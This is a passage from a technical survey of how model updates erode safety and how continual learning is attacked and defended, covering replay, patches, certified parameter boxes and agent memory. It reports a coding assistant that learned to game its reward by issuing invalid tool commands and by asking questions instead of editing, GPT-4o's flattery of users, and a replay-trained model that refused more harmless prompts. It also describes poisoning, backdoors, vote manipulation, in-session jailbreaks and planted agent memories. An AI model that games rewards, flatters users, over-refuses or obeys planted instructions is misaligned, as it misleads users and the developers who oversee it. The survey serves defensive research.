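Learning without Forgetting is a form of regularisation that penalises changes in the model's internal response to the new training data, instead of changes in its parameters. Model merging waits until safety training and training on the new task are both complete, then combines the parameter changes from each. Dark Experience Replay stores old prompts with the safe model's output scores and trains the new model to reproduce those scores. For the mathematics task, it needed only 250 safety examples, equal to 5% of the amount of new data.

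Much of the safety loss appears to be forgetting, because reminders of the old task largely prevent it. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) did badly, leaving 44.8% of answers unsafe after mathematics training and reducing the model's coding ability by more than half.

Replay can also make a model refuse more harmless prompts. In a harder version of the experiment, where one training example in ten was harmful, the model trained with Dark Experience Replay refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.0% with Learning without Forgetting. The main tests used fixed collections of requests, so a model that refuses those may still fail against an adaptive attack, as many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues examined did.

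### One safety patch after another

Retraining a large model for every newly found problem is expensive, so some researchers propose small patches. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) place 50 trainable vectors in front of the model's input and leave the model's parameters unchanged. For Llama-2-7B, the patch adds only 0.003% more parameters.

A first patch cut the model's rate of toxic output from 100% to 43% on 120 prompts chosen to provoke toxic language. Arif and colleagues then tried several ways of adding a second repair to reduce gender bias.

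| What they did | Toxic rate | Gender bias score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 100% | 0.66 |
| Toxicity patch only | 43% | 0.70 |
| Same patch, then trained on bias | 58% | 0.09 |
| Same patch, then trained on bias with replay | 58% | 0.03 |
| Second patch added to a frozen first one, with replay | 83% | 0.15 |
| Average of two separately trained patches | 100% | 0.60 |

Training the same patch on the second problem, bias, fixed most of it but undid about a quarter of the earlier reduction in toxicity. The toxic rate was still 58%, even though half of the replayed training mixture came from the toxicity problem. This is much less encouraging than the results for Dark Experience Replay, though Arif and colleagues tested the combination on only one model.

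The frozen patch lost most of its benefit even though its parameters could not change, presumably because the model processes both patches together and the second alters the effect of the first. Separate parameters protect old behaviour only if the new parameters do not interfere with the old ones in use. A developer who tested each patch alone would have missed the problem.

### Feedback loops in a coding assistant

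Learning from user reactions creates a feedback loop, because the model later learns from reactions to its own behaviour. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of word fragments from users' sessions and converts the users' reactions into rewards. Engineers then update the model and test it before release. In a live comparison, this method raised the share of edits that users kept by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

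The loop also taught the model two unwanted behaviours. Cursor originally discarded examples containing invalid commands to software tools, so the model learned to avoid penalties by issuing such commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Engineers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, the model began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until monitoring revealed the problem and engineers changed the reward.

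Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make this kind of cheating easier to catch than simulated tests do, because people who need working code will complain. They add that raising the reward must improve the model if the reward captures what users want. That condition is harder to meet when users like an answer that is bad for them.

Models also deteriorate when they are repeatedly trained on text or images that earlier models generated. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) distinguishes this decline, called model collapse, from forgetting, which comes from interference between old and new tasks.

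### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April. By 27 April it had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

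The GPT-4o update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

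Several new rewards can together change which answer training favours, even if none of them does so alone. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer one point higher than a flattering one, and each of three new rewards scores the flattering answer 0.4 points higher. With any one of the new rewards, the frank answer still wins by 0.6 points. With all three, it loses by 0.2, so training favours flattery. Testing each change separately would not reveal this.

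OpenAI tested the combined model before release. The model did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But none of the evaluations measured sycophancy, and the user trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward, so a model that had learned to win approval would naturally do well in the trial. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the measured results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

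OpenAI says that user ratings probably amplified the shift and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it does not say how much of the problem came from the ratings. The company withdrew the update within days, so its account is not evidence of a loop that ran for many rounds.

OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before release, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to try some updates with volunteers first. The sycophancy test should help if the same problem returns, but the other two measures are more likely to catch a problem that nobody has thought to test for.

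OpenAI could also undo the damage quickly because it still had a recent version it trusted. A product that updated every five hours would have gone through about 19 more versions in the four days between the start of the release and the start of the rollback. Its developer would have had to work out which versions were affected, and restoring an older one would also have removed any improvements made since.

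## How attackers exploit a system that keeps learning

The GPT-4o update went wrong by accident, but an attacker who can influence what a system learns from can cause lasting changes to it through data poisoning.

Suppose the linear classifier learns from data that its users submit. The example input x scores 2 and should get "yes". An attacker submits an exact copy of x with the label "no", and one training step with a rate of 0.001 gives:

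w(new) = w(old) − 0.001 × x
new score of x = 2 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 1

A second copy lowers the score to zero, which is on the boundary, and a third lowers it to −1. The classifier now outputs "no" for the unaltered input, whoever submits it, whereas in the earlier evasion attack the attacker had to alter the input each time. As with ordinary forgetting, the scores of inputs that resemble x also fall.

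Training on honest data may not repair this. An honest example that agrees with x in exactly half of the features has zero overlap with x, so training on a million such examples would leave the score of x at −1.

How far the damage spreads depends on what the system changes when it learns.

| What the attacker supplies | What changes | Who is affected | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data or votes | Shared parameters | Every user of the new version | Until more training or a rollback removes it |
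| Messages to a model that learns as it talks | Temporary parameters | The attacker's own session | Until the session ends |
| A document that an agent reads | Stored memory | The agent's user | Until someone deletes the memory and any copies |

### Damage from a single poisoned task

*Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) tests how much harm an attacker with very little access could do. The attacker supplies the data for one task in a sequence, never sees the model and knows nothing about the other tasks. The attacker applies ordinary image corruptions, such as blur, and leaves the labels correct. In the "bait" version, the attacker corrupts only half of the classes in the task. The model can then tell some classes apart by the corruption, so it can fit the training data while learning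 less about what the objects look like.

In one experiment, they divided CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each and poisoned the third task with bait. The table shows by how many percentage points the poisoning reduced final accuracy when a network learned all the classes together, and when it learned the tasks one at a time using Learning without Forgetting.

| Classes | Learned together | Learned in turn |
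|---|---|---|
| Before the poisoned task | +0.4 | −18.5 |
| In the poisoned task | −47.4 | −8.3 |
| After the poisoned task | +0.3 | −13.7 |

The poisoning harmed only the poisoned task when the network learned all the tasks together, because training also included clean images of the other classes. When the network learned the tasks one at a time, it spent a whole stage training on poisoned data alone, which damaged both old and new knowledge.

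The result depends on the method. With EWC, the attack hardly affected later tasks, although EWC reached only 18.2% on CIFAR-10 without an attack. Making regularisation ten times stronger reduced the loss on later tasks by about 40% but more than doubled the loss on earlier ones. The attacker also has to corrupt nearly every image in the chosen classes, which is realistic mainly when one supplier provides all the data for a task.

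Ordinary testing can miss the attack. Developers often test the model on a held-out part of each new data set, and if the set is poisoned, that part is too. In these experiments, accuracy on the poisoned test data looked reasonable even though accuracy on clean images had dropped.

Pawlak and colleagues defend against these attacks by saving the model before each task, checking the trained model for signs of poisoning, and restoring the saved version if the check fails. The check measures how much training changed the responses of the network's layers and compares this with the change caused by a task known to be clean. It caught 80% of the simpler attacks, with an overall accuracy of 92.3%, and 60% of the bait attacks, with an overall accuracy of 86.2%. However, 92% of the test tasks were clean, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been 92% accurate. For bait attacks, the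 figures imply that about two in three alarms were false, and each false alarm discards a clean update.

Replaying old examples may be a better defence here. Pawlak and colleagues note that clean stored examples counter the attack by making training more like learning everything at once. This works only if the attacker has not also poisoned the stored examples.

### Blocking what a model has yet to learn

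In *Catastrophic Learning*, Kluss and Bunzel (2026) study learning blockers, which are poisoned data that stop a model from learning something, possibly in a later update. They imagine a cancer detector that developers update as researchers discover new types of cancer. Poisoned data in one update could stop the detector from learning to recognise a type added in the next.

For example, suppose the linear classifier gives an input a score of −0.5, and the developer's later correction, one honest example labelled "yes", would raise it to 0.5. If an attacker first submits three copies of the input labelled "no", the score falls to −3.5, and the honest example raises it only to −2.5.

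The attacker in this study knows that the model learns continually, has the data for at least one batch and knows a label from another. A malicious employee or someone with access to the database could alter the whole batch. One attack swaps labels, such as labeling handwritten 2s as "9" before the model has seen any real 9s. Another swaps images, putting pictures of 9s under the label "2". Four others make small changes with projected gradient descent, for which the attacker needs a copy of the model or a good imitation.

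Kluss and Bunzel taught networks the ten classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 one at a time. They used three learning methods on CIFAR-10. iCaRL and ER-ACE replay stored examples, while Dynamically Expandable Representation (DER) adds new feature detectors for each task and freezes the old ones. On MNIST they used only iCaRL. They report 4,480 simulations, although their breakdown adds up to 4,500. Half were comparison runs without an attack.

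| What the attacker changed | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Labels of an earlier batch | Accuracy on the later class fell by up to 62 points on MNIST and 40 on CIFAR-10 |
| Images of an earlier batch, swapped completely | Accuracy on the later class fell by up to 60 points on MNIST, with mixed results on CIFAR-10, where forgetting reached about 25 points |
| Images of the target class itself, slightly | Accuracy on clean images of that class fell to near zero in almost every case |
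| Images of the batch before it, slightly | Mostly small losses, no change or gains |

The most dramatic results, those near zero, came when the attacker altered the images from which the model was learning the class. The hidden attack on a future class, which leaves that class's own images clean, mostly failed. In one version of this attack, iCaRL learned the future class better than usual in five of eight cases. Kluss and Bunzel describe the small changes as hard to see, but their limit of 6 on the Euclidean size of each change would be 12 times the usual limit for CIFAR-10 if they measured colour values on the same scale.

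The label-swapping attack is therefore the strongest evidence that poisoning can block later learning. But it mislabels an entire batch, so a person who checked a few images before training would probably notice. Kluss and Bunzel did not test a defence, and they leave open whether poisoning a small part of a batch would be enough.

### Hidden triggers that survive further training

Further training may make a model forget a backdoor and stop responding to its trigger. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*, point out that methods which prevent forgetting can also preserve a backdoor. Regularisation limits changes to the parameters that contain the backdoor, replay may repeatedly train the model on stored poisoned examples, and freezing those parameters prevents later updates from changing them.

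In one test on CIFAR-10, a model trained with GEM classified 93.7% of clean images correctly, yet the trigger worked 47.2% of the time. On CIFAR-100, the same kind of attack worked only 2.5% of the time. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference between the data sets may be partly due to chance.

Attackers can compromise language models by planting text in public data used for training. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a security researcher who placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, which let users bypass the model's safety training. Banerjee and Aarne also cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. A larger data set therefore does not necessarily weaken the effect of poisoned documents.

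Lin and colleagues try to remove poisoned images before training. They use a fixed, pretrained network to describe each image and divide every class into two groups of similar images. A shared trigger tends to make poisoned images resemble one another, so their method usually treats the tighter group as suspicious. It trains on the rest, then relabels the suspicious images and adds back those that would affect training as a typical image of the new class does. They report better results than the continual-learning methods they compared it with. Their proof assumes that poisoned images form a distinct group, which an adaptive attacker would try to prevent.

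Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping records of where training data came from and which models were trained on it. These records would help a developer find the affected model versions once someone discovers poisoned data, but they would not reveal an unknown trigger.

### A case that no learner can guarantee to solve

Detection is hardest when poisoned data looks like a real change in the world. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) study when the error of regularisation methods such as elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is certain to shrink to zero as the number of tasks grows. These methods penalise changes to the model, and the developer can set the strength of the penalty separately for each direction of change and each task.

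| Poisoned tasks | Size of the changes | Do they shift the average? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed share | Limited | Yes | No guarantee possible in some cases |
| A fixed share | Grows with the number of tasks | Yes or no | No guarantee possible in some cases |
| A fixed number | Grows with the number of tasks | Yes or no | Guarantee possible |
| A fixed share | Limited | No | Guarantee possible |

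A learner with a single parameter is enough to prove the first row. Suppose the true value is 10, and each task supplies one reading, equal to 10 plus a random error that averages zero. The update is then a weighted average, with a weight c between 0 and 1:

new estimate = c × old estimate + (1 − c) × reading

The attacker adds 3 to every reading. After any number of tasks, the average error is

3 + (product of all the weights c) × (starting error − 3)

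If the product shrinks to zero, the estimate settles around 13. Otherwise, the learner never fully corrects its starting error, even without an attack. No choice of weights avoids both problems. The poisoned readings look exactly like genuine readings of a true value of 13, so a learner that rejected them would also reject a real change from 10 to 13.

In the second row, the attacker adds noise that averages zero but whose variance grows with the number of tasks. Averaging T readings whose noise has variance M leaves a variance of about M/T, which does not shrink to zero if M grows as fast as T.

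### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows that some problems have no guarantee, not that every such attack succeeds. Its proof also uses an attacker who poisons every task, which is the largest fixed share that Hu and Duan's definition allows.

The damage can be much smaller when most tasks are clean. Suppose the true value is 10, the ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker adds 300 to one reading in five. A plain average would settle at 70, but a learner that kept all the readings and took their median would settle near 10.3. The remaining error is small enough for many purposes.

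When every reading is poisoned, however, the problem goes beyond regularisation, because a learner that replays old data, or stores all of it, receives the same readings as it would if the true value were 13. It needs information from outside the stream, such as a few measurements that the attacker cannot alter.

Hu and Duan leave a theory of replay to future work, but they test one replay method, iCaRL. It resisted occasional poisoning better than EWC because its stored examples were mostly clean. When poisoning was frequent, it did significantly worse than the regularisation methods.

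### Two kinds of poisoning with a provable defence

When the attacker can poison only a fixed number of tasks, Hu and Duan have the learner compare each update with the previous one, after removing the influence of earlier history. If the two differ too much, the learner discards both and returns to the model it had before them. With K poisoned tasks out of T, the remaining error is at most proportional to K²/T, so if K doubles, T must quadruple to keep the same bound.

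This guarantee assumes a linear model, data that are informative in every direction, a known level of noise and an attacker who changes only the answers. It also assumes that the true relationship is the same in every task. This last assumption seriously limits the guarantee, since operators often update a system because the relationship has changed.

In experiments with 10 poisoned tasks out of 100, a simpler version of the check found every attack, both on a pretrained model with one trainable layer and on a small network trained from scratch. The pretrained model's accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked model, so accuracy alone was a poor way to detect the poison, as in the single-task experiments.

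The other case that can be defended against is limited noise that averages zero, even if it affects every task. Rejecting suspicious tasks would then leave nothing to learn from, so the defence makes updates less sensitive in the directions where noise does the most harm. Hu and Duan prove that this speeds up learning in the special case where those directions stay the same. But an attacker who can shift the average has little reason to add noise that cancels out, so this case probably covers fewer real attacks.

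### Votes from a single user

Microsoft's Tay is the best-known example of users corrupting a chatbot, but it is weak evidence about poisoning. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it had posted racist and abusive messages. Some of the worst posts came from a feature that repeated whatever a user told it to, which requires no learning, though people often describe Tay as having learned these views from its users. In its apology, Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability but did not explain whether users' messages had changed any of Tay's parameters.

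*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated a clearer case on small open models. The attacker has an ordinary account and can only write prompts and vote on the answers. The prompts sometimes lead the model to produce a false or insecure answer, and the attacker votes for that answer when it appears. The provider later trains on these votes along with everyone else's. In the standard test, 200 of 2,000 training examples came from the attacker. The table shows how often the trained model gave the attacker's answer.

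| What the attacker taught | Multiple-choice questions | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal is real | 65% (5% before) | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 80.7% (34% before) | No clear effect |
| Insecure program code | 53% | 60% |

The model could thus learn to prefer a false statement when someone offered it as an option, without learning to produce it unprompted. In a preliminary test where 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, the model gave false answers in 16% of open-ended responses. Insecure code was easier to teach, perhaps because the model already knew how to write it.

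Honest votes did little to dilute the attack. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. This fits the linear example, where honest data that do not overlap with the target leave the target's score unchanged. General test scores barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the attack's effect.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the training method. The main results used a method that learns from separate positive and negative votes. With Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from pairs of answers, the effect was much smaller, at about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones, although Hillel and colleagues call the two methods comparable.

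They did not test a defence. A provider could limit how much any one account contributes to training, which would force an attacker to open many accounts. The provider could also ignore votes on answers that the user's own prompt supplied.

### Learning within a conversation

An attacker can influence a model's parameters faster if the model updates them during a conversation. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that trains a small set of extra parameters on each user message and discards them when the session ends. An attack therefore affects only the attacker's own session, where it can weaken the model's refusals.

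Gradually escalating requests can jailbreak a model even when it isn't learning. To isolate the effect of learning, Feng and colleagues sent the same 100 message sequences to four open models with updates switched on and off. Updates raised the average success rate by 13 percentage points when the model gave one final answer, and by 22.25 points when the attacker could take the best of ten. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best-of-ten rate rose from 20% to 51%.

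The increase depended mainly on what the model trained on. When the model answered the attacker's messages but trained on harmless text about the same subject, or on unrelated text, most of the increase disappeared.

Screening messages before the model learns from them worked well. An existing safety classifier flagged all 100 sequences before the final request, at about the seventh message on average. A detector that looked for suspicious changes in the model's predictions missed all 73 successful attacks on one model. The detector compared the model's predictions on a fixed set of harmful requests before and after the session, but the updates mostly affected the attacker's own request.

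An adaptive attacker could try to write messages that pass the classifier, but this might weaken the attack, because two other series of messages that avoided openly harmful content did not consistently benefit from the updates. Feng and colleagues did not optimise an attack against the classifier, so its perfect score may not hold against such an attack.

### False memories in agents

Ordinary prompt injection ends with the session, but an attack on an agent with stored memory can carry over into later conversations without changing any parameters. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested documents that plant a false memory about the user. For example, the agent might store that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. The attacker cannot see the memory store and takes no part in the later conversation.

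The attack succeeds only if the assistant stores the memory, retrieves it later and acts on it. GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of the planted memories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 that were meant to influence its actions as an agent. In conversation tests that covered all three stages, the attack changed the assistant's behaviour as intended in 41.0% to 73.9% of cases, depending on the model.

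Defences against ordinary prompt injection do not solve this problem, according to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026). It points out that agents retrieve memories without checking where they came from. An agent could record the source of each memory and refuse to treat text from a document as the user's own preference. It would have to keep that record when it summarises or merges memories. Pulipaka and colleagues found that some defences reduced the number of planted memories, but the protection varied between models and adaptive attacks could weaken it.

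People can read and delete an agent's memories, which is much harder to do with a model's parameters. *MemoryGraft* (2025) describes an attack that uses false records of past work to influence an agent until someone purges its memory. However, deleting the original record may not be enough. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tracked poisoned memories through five memory systems and found that all five were vulnerable and that the poison could spread. An agent that acts on a false memory may record the action as a new memory, which repeats the false instruction. To clean up, an operator needs to know which later memories came from the poisoned one.

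## Guarantees that hold across updates

An update can damage a system by accident or because someone poisoned the update's training data. In both cases, the developer tested and certified the old parameters, but users get the new ones. A developer can respond in three ways.

| Response | What the developer can rely on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the model | Earlier results still describe the parameters in use | Accuracy falls as the world changes, and known weaknesses remain |
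| Verify each new version | Fresh results for that version | Every release needs more computation and often new test cases |
| Prove in advance that a range of updates is safe | Every version within the range meets the requirement | The range may exclude updates that the model needs |

### Freezing all or part of the model

Freezing a model's parameters prevents forgetting and keeps poisoned data from changing them. But it would not have helped the yearbook networks, which lost accuracy without any update. A frozen model can also behave differently when the software around it or an agent's stored memory changes.

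A compromise is to freeze only the parameters responsible for safe behaviour and train the rest, but this requires identifying those parameters. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested four published methods for doing so in language models. They could not reproduce the results of one method. They ran each of the other three on ten collections of harmful requests, then divided the number of components the method identified with all ten collections by the number it identified with at least one. A reliable method would score close to 1. Most scores were between 0.28 and 0.72, and one was 0.01. The scores fell further when the researchers excluded components that also matter for harmless requests.

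This measure is strict, because it excludes any component not found with every collection. Still, a developer who froze only the components found with one collection would probably leave other important components free to change. Frozen parameters can also lose their effect when the parameters around them change, as happened with the frozen toxicity patch.

### Verifying each version

Repeating a proof for every version can be slow. Randomised smoothing took 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet photograph on 2019 hardware, so recertifying 10,000 photographs after an update would take almost 13 days on the same machine.

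Verifiers that use branch-and-bound normally start from scratch after even a small change to the network. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that reuses part of the old proof. IVAN records how the verifier split the problem for the old network, removes the splits that helped little, and begins the new proof from the cases that remain. In a small worked example, this cuts the number of bounds the verifier must compute from nine to three. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times faster than starting from scratch on image classifiers and 3.8 times faster on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. That speedup helps with occasional releases but is probably too small for a product that updates every few hours.

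*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) describes a way to avoid repeating some proofs after an update. The verifier computes its bounds for an interval of possible weights, and the result remains valid as long as later weights stay inside that interval. A wider interval allows larger updates but makes the bounds looser.

### A region of safe parameters

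Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, turn this idea into a method for continual learning. The developer first states a requirement, such as an error rate below 10% on an earlier task. The method then looks for a region of parameter space, around the current parameters, in which every model meets the requirement. The region is usually a box that sets a minimum and maximum value for each parameter.

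To check a box, the method uses interval bounds, which a verifier normally applies to a range of inputs, and applies them to a range of parameters. Both ranges can also vary at once. Suppose the linear classifier must keep answering "yes" to the example input when an attacker changes each feature by up to 0.01, and later training may move each weight by up to r. The interval rule gives

lowest score = 2 − (100 × 0.01) − (1,000 × r) − (1,000 × r × 0.01) = 1 − 1,010r

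The three subtracted terms are the effect of the attack on the current weights, the effect of the new weights on the unaltered input, and the extra effect of the attack on the changed part of the weights. The result is positive when r is below about 0.00099. The exact limit is 0.00100, so the interval rule underestimates it only slightly here.

The method then makes the box as large as possible, because a box that contains only the current parameters is safe but allows no learning. It alternates between widening the intervals and adjusting a penalty, which grows while the bound on the error is above the limit. Because accuracy changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient, the search uses the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. The final certificate uses accuracy itself.

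Training can then use any data and any algorithm. After each step, the method projects the parameters, moving any that have left their intervals back to the nearest permitted value. When the model learns several tasks in turn, its parameters must stay inside the boxes for all earlier tasks.

Projection also limits poisoning. Each of the three mislabelled copies in the previous section's attack moved every weight by 0.001. With the box in place, no weight can move by more than 0.00099 in total, so the score cannot fall below 1.01 however many copies the attacker submits. The guarantee applies only to the stated requirement, so poisoned data can still stop the model from learning a new task or teach it something harmful that the requirement does not cover.

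### Safe updates outside the box

The box also excludes many harmless updates. For example, the new case z from the section on forgetting scores 2 but should get "no". Within the box, training can lower its score only to 1.01, so the classifier never learns the correct answer. Three steps in the direction that A-GEM would choose lower the score of z to −0.25 and leave the example input's score at 2, but the box excludes them because they move every weight by at least 0.0015.

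A developer who knows what kind of data is coming can choose a better box. The two inputs differ in 250 features. Suppose the box lets the weights on those features move by up to 0.009, but only in the direction that raises the example input's score, and fixes the other 750 weights. The lowest possible score for the example input under attack then stays close to 1, and moving the 250 weights by the full 0.009 lowers the score of z to −0.25.

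Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested a lookahead buffer, a small sample of future data, on a network that learned to recognise two handwritten digits and then two more. With an ordinary box, average accuracy on the second pair was 20%. Fixing the 5% of weights that mattered most for the first pair raised it to 39%. Using the buffer to choose which weights to leave free, and fixing the other 82.5%, raised it to 73%. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 15 points or more.

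### From test cases to a guarantee

The bound on the error comes from a finite number of test cases, so it needs a correction for chance. For an error rate, the true figure is, with probability 1 − β, no higher than

measured bound + √(ln(1/β) / (2N))

where N is the number of independent test cases. With 1,000 cases and 99% confidence, the correction is about 4.8 percentage points. To prove an error below 10%, the developer therefore needs a measured bound below 5.2%. With 10,000 cases the correction falls to 1.5 points.

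For each test case, the developer counts an error if the bounds allow any model in the region to get it wrong. The resulting rate is an upper bound on the error rate of every model in the region, so one correction covers every update inside it and the developer does not need new test cases for each version.

However, the formula is valid only if the developer fixed the region before looking at the cases. If the method widens the region until the error on 1,000 cases just meets the limit, the region will tend to fit those cases better than new ones, and the measured bound will be too low. The simplest remedy is to shape the region with one set of cases and certify it with another. If the developer saves ten candidate regions and certifies them all on the same fresh cases, the correction rises from 4.8 to about 5.9 points.

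Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say the evaluation cases should be held out from training. But the algorithm in their paper uses the same data to train the model and to compute the region, and they describe no separate set for certification. If they ran it that way, their certificates could be too optimistic by an amount the formula does not account for.

### Results for the region method

On sequences of digit and CIFAR-10 tasks, the method's accuracy was generally competitive with that of ordinary continual-learning methods, which offer no guarantee. Learning two digit tasks took 43.2 seconds, compared with 16.1 for ordinary training. Computing the region took 12.9 of the 43.2 seconds.

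The digit experiments covered a whole network, but a small one with two convolutional layers and one further layer. The CIFAR-10 experiments trained all of a larger network, ResNet18, on the first task, but only its last layer on later tasks. An appendix instead describes a small classifier on top of the network. Under either description, the certificate does not cover changes to the rest of the network.

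The same limit applies to the tests with language models. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used five existing models to turn text into lists of numbers, and trained a single layer on those numbers to recognise hate speech. They then updated the layer on five other hate speech datasets, and certified that it would keep a substantial part of its accuracy on the original dataset. The language models never changed, so the results do not show that the method can protect a chatbot's refusals.

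The method is difficult to apply to larger networks because interval bounds become looser with depth and width. An interval on an early layer's weights widens the range of everything later layers compute, so the method tends to give early layers very narrow intervals. In a deep enough network, the early layers may be unable to change at all, and most of the learning has to happen in the last layers.

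### InterContiNet

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (2022) describes an earlier method, InterContiNet, that also keeps parameters inside boxes. InterContiNet trains the model on a task, puts a wide box around the resulting parameters, and shrinks the box until even the worst model inside it is accurate enough. The box for each new task must lie inside the previous one. If the network reaches 95.3% accuracy on the first task and the developer asks to keep 95% of that, accuracy on the first task's training data can never fall below about 90.5%.

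The table gives average accuracy after five tasks. In the harder versions, the network has to choose among all ten classes without being given the task an image belongs to.

| Test | EWC | Learning without Forgetting | InterContiNet | All tasks learned together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, task known | 97.0% | 97.0% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Digits, task unknown | 18.9% | 49.4% | 40.7% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, task known | 67.3% | 93.0% | 72.6% | 93.1% |
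| CIFAR-10, task unknown | 11.8% | 13.9% | 19.1% | 82.7% |

A guarantee against forgetting does not ensure that a model learns well. InterContiNet's 19.1% was the best result among the three continual methods in the last row, but it is of little practical use. The guarantee applies to the training data, so it has no correction for sampling. The method does not work with batch normalisation, a common component whose stored averages change during training. The boxes can also shrink until the model can learn nothing more, although this did not happen in a test with 20 tasks.

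The 2025 method improves on InterContiNet mainly because it searches for the largest safe box, whereas InterContiNet stops at the first one that is good enough. In tests by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, InterContiNet's boxes often collapsed, and InterContiNet took 51.8 seconds to compute a region on the two digit tasks, about four times as long as their 2025 method.

### SHIELD and certificates for old tasks

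These methods protect accuracy. SHIELD, which the section on continued learning introduced, aims to preserve certificates against adversarial examples as well. For each certified image, Krukowski and colleagues define a certified margin M, which is the lowest score that the correct class can get within the perturbation budget, minus the highest score that any rival can get. Their theorem says that the certificate survives an update if

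Δ ≤ M / 2

where Δ is the largest change that the update makes to any class score for that image. The reasoning is that the correct class can lose at most Δ and a rival can gain at most Δ, so the margin shrinks by at most 2Δ.

The theorem defines Δ only at the unaltered image, while the certificate covers every altered version within the budget. The linear classifier provides a counterexample. Suppose an update raises the size of the weights from 0.1 to 0.3 for the 490 features that oppose "yes" in the example input and for 490 of those that favour it. The changes cancel, so the score is still 2 and Δ is zero. But the absolute weights now add up to 296 instead of 100, and the certified radius falls from 0.02 to about 0.007. The update therefore meets the theorem's condition but invalidates a certificate for changes of 0.01. The theorem would hold if Δ were the largest change over all permitted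 versions of the image.

During training, SHIELD penalizes changes to the parameters generated for earlier tasks. It does not enforce the condition itself, because checking it for every image at every step would take too much computation. Krukowski and colleagues checked the condition after training and found that it held for 97.70% of the certified images on digits with shuffled pixels, 95.63% on rotated digits and 99.00% on CIFAR-100. Because of the gap in the theorem, these figures show that scores for unaltered images changed little, but not that the certificates still hold. A developer can check the certificates by recomputing the interval bounds for the final network, which is quick. But the developer then has to verify each version after the update and has no guarantee beforehand.

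SHIELD's good results under attack do not depend on the theorem, but most require the task label. Without the label, the system runs the network for every task and picks the one with the most certain prediction. The table shows average accuracy after all tasks. MiniImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Test | AutoAttack, task label given | AutoAttack, no label | Clean images, no label |
|---|---|---|---|
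| Digits, shuffled pixels | 80.1% | 79.8% | 97.5% |
| Digits, rotated | 82.9% | 36.9% | 42.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 15.2% | 23.1% |
| MiniImageNet | 57.9% | 12.7% | 19.2% |

The method still works on shuffled digits, probably because the images in each task look completely different from those in the other tasks. On the remaining tests, the system often picks the wrong network even without an attack.

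### Guarantees for agents

A requirement is easier to certify when the developer can list every situation it covers. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the region method to agents that move around small grids, such as a frozen lake with holes. It lists every position from which some move could lead into a hole, and requires the agent's preferred move to be safe in all of them. Because the list is complete, the guarantee needs no correction for sampling.

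To find the region, the method needs a condition that changes smoothly with the parameters, so it uses the total probability that the agent gives to safe moves. If three of the four moves in a position are safe and their total probability is above 3/4, at least one of them has a probability above 1/4. The unsafe move has a probability below 1/4, so the agent's most probable move must be safe.

The agents trained on one lake and then on another with holes in different places. All of them mastered the second. The table shows how safe they still were on the first, averaged over ten runs.

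| Method | Dangerous positions with a safe preferred move | Journeys without a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88% | 10% |
| EWC | 94% | 60% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% |

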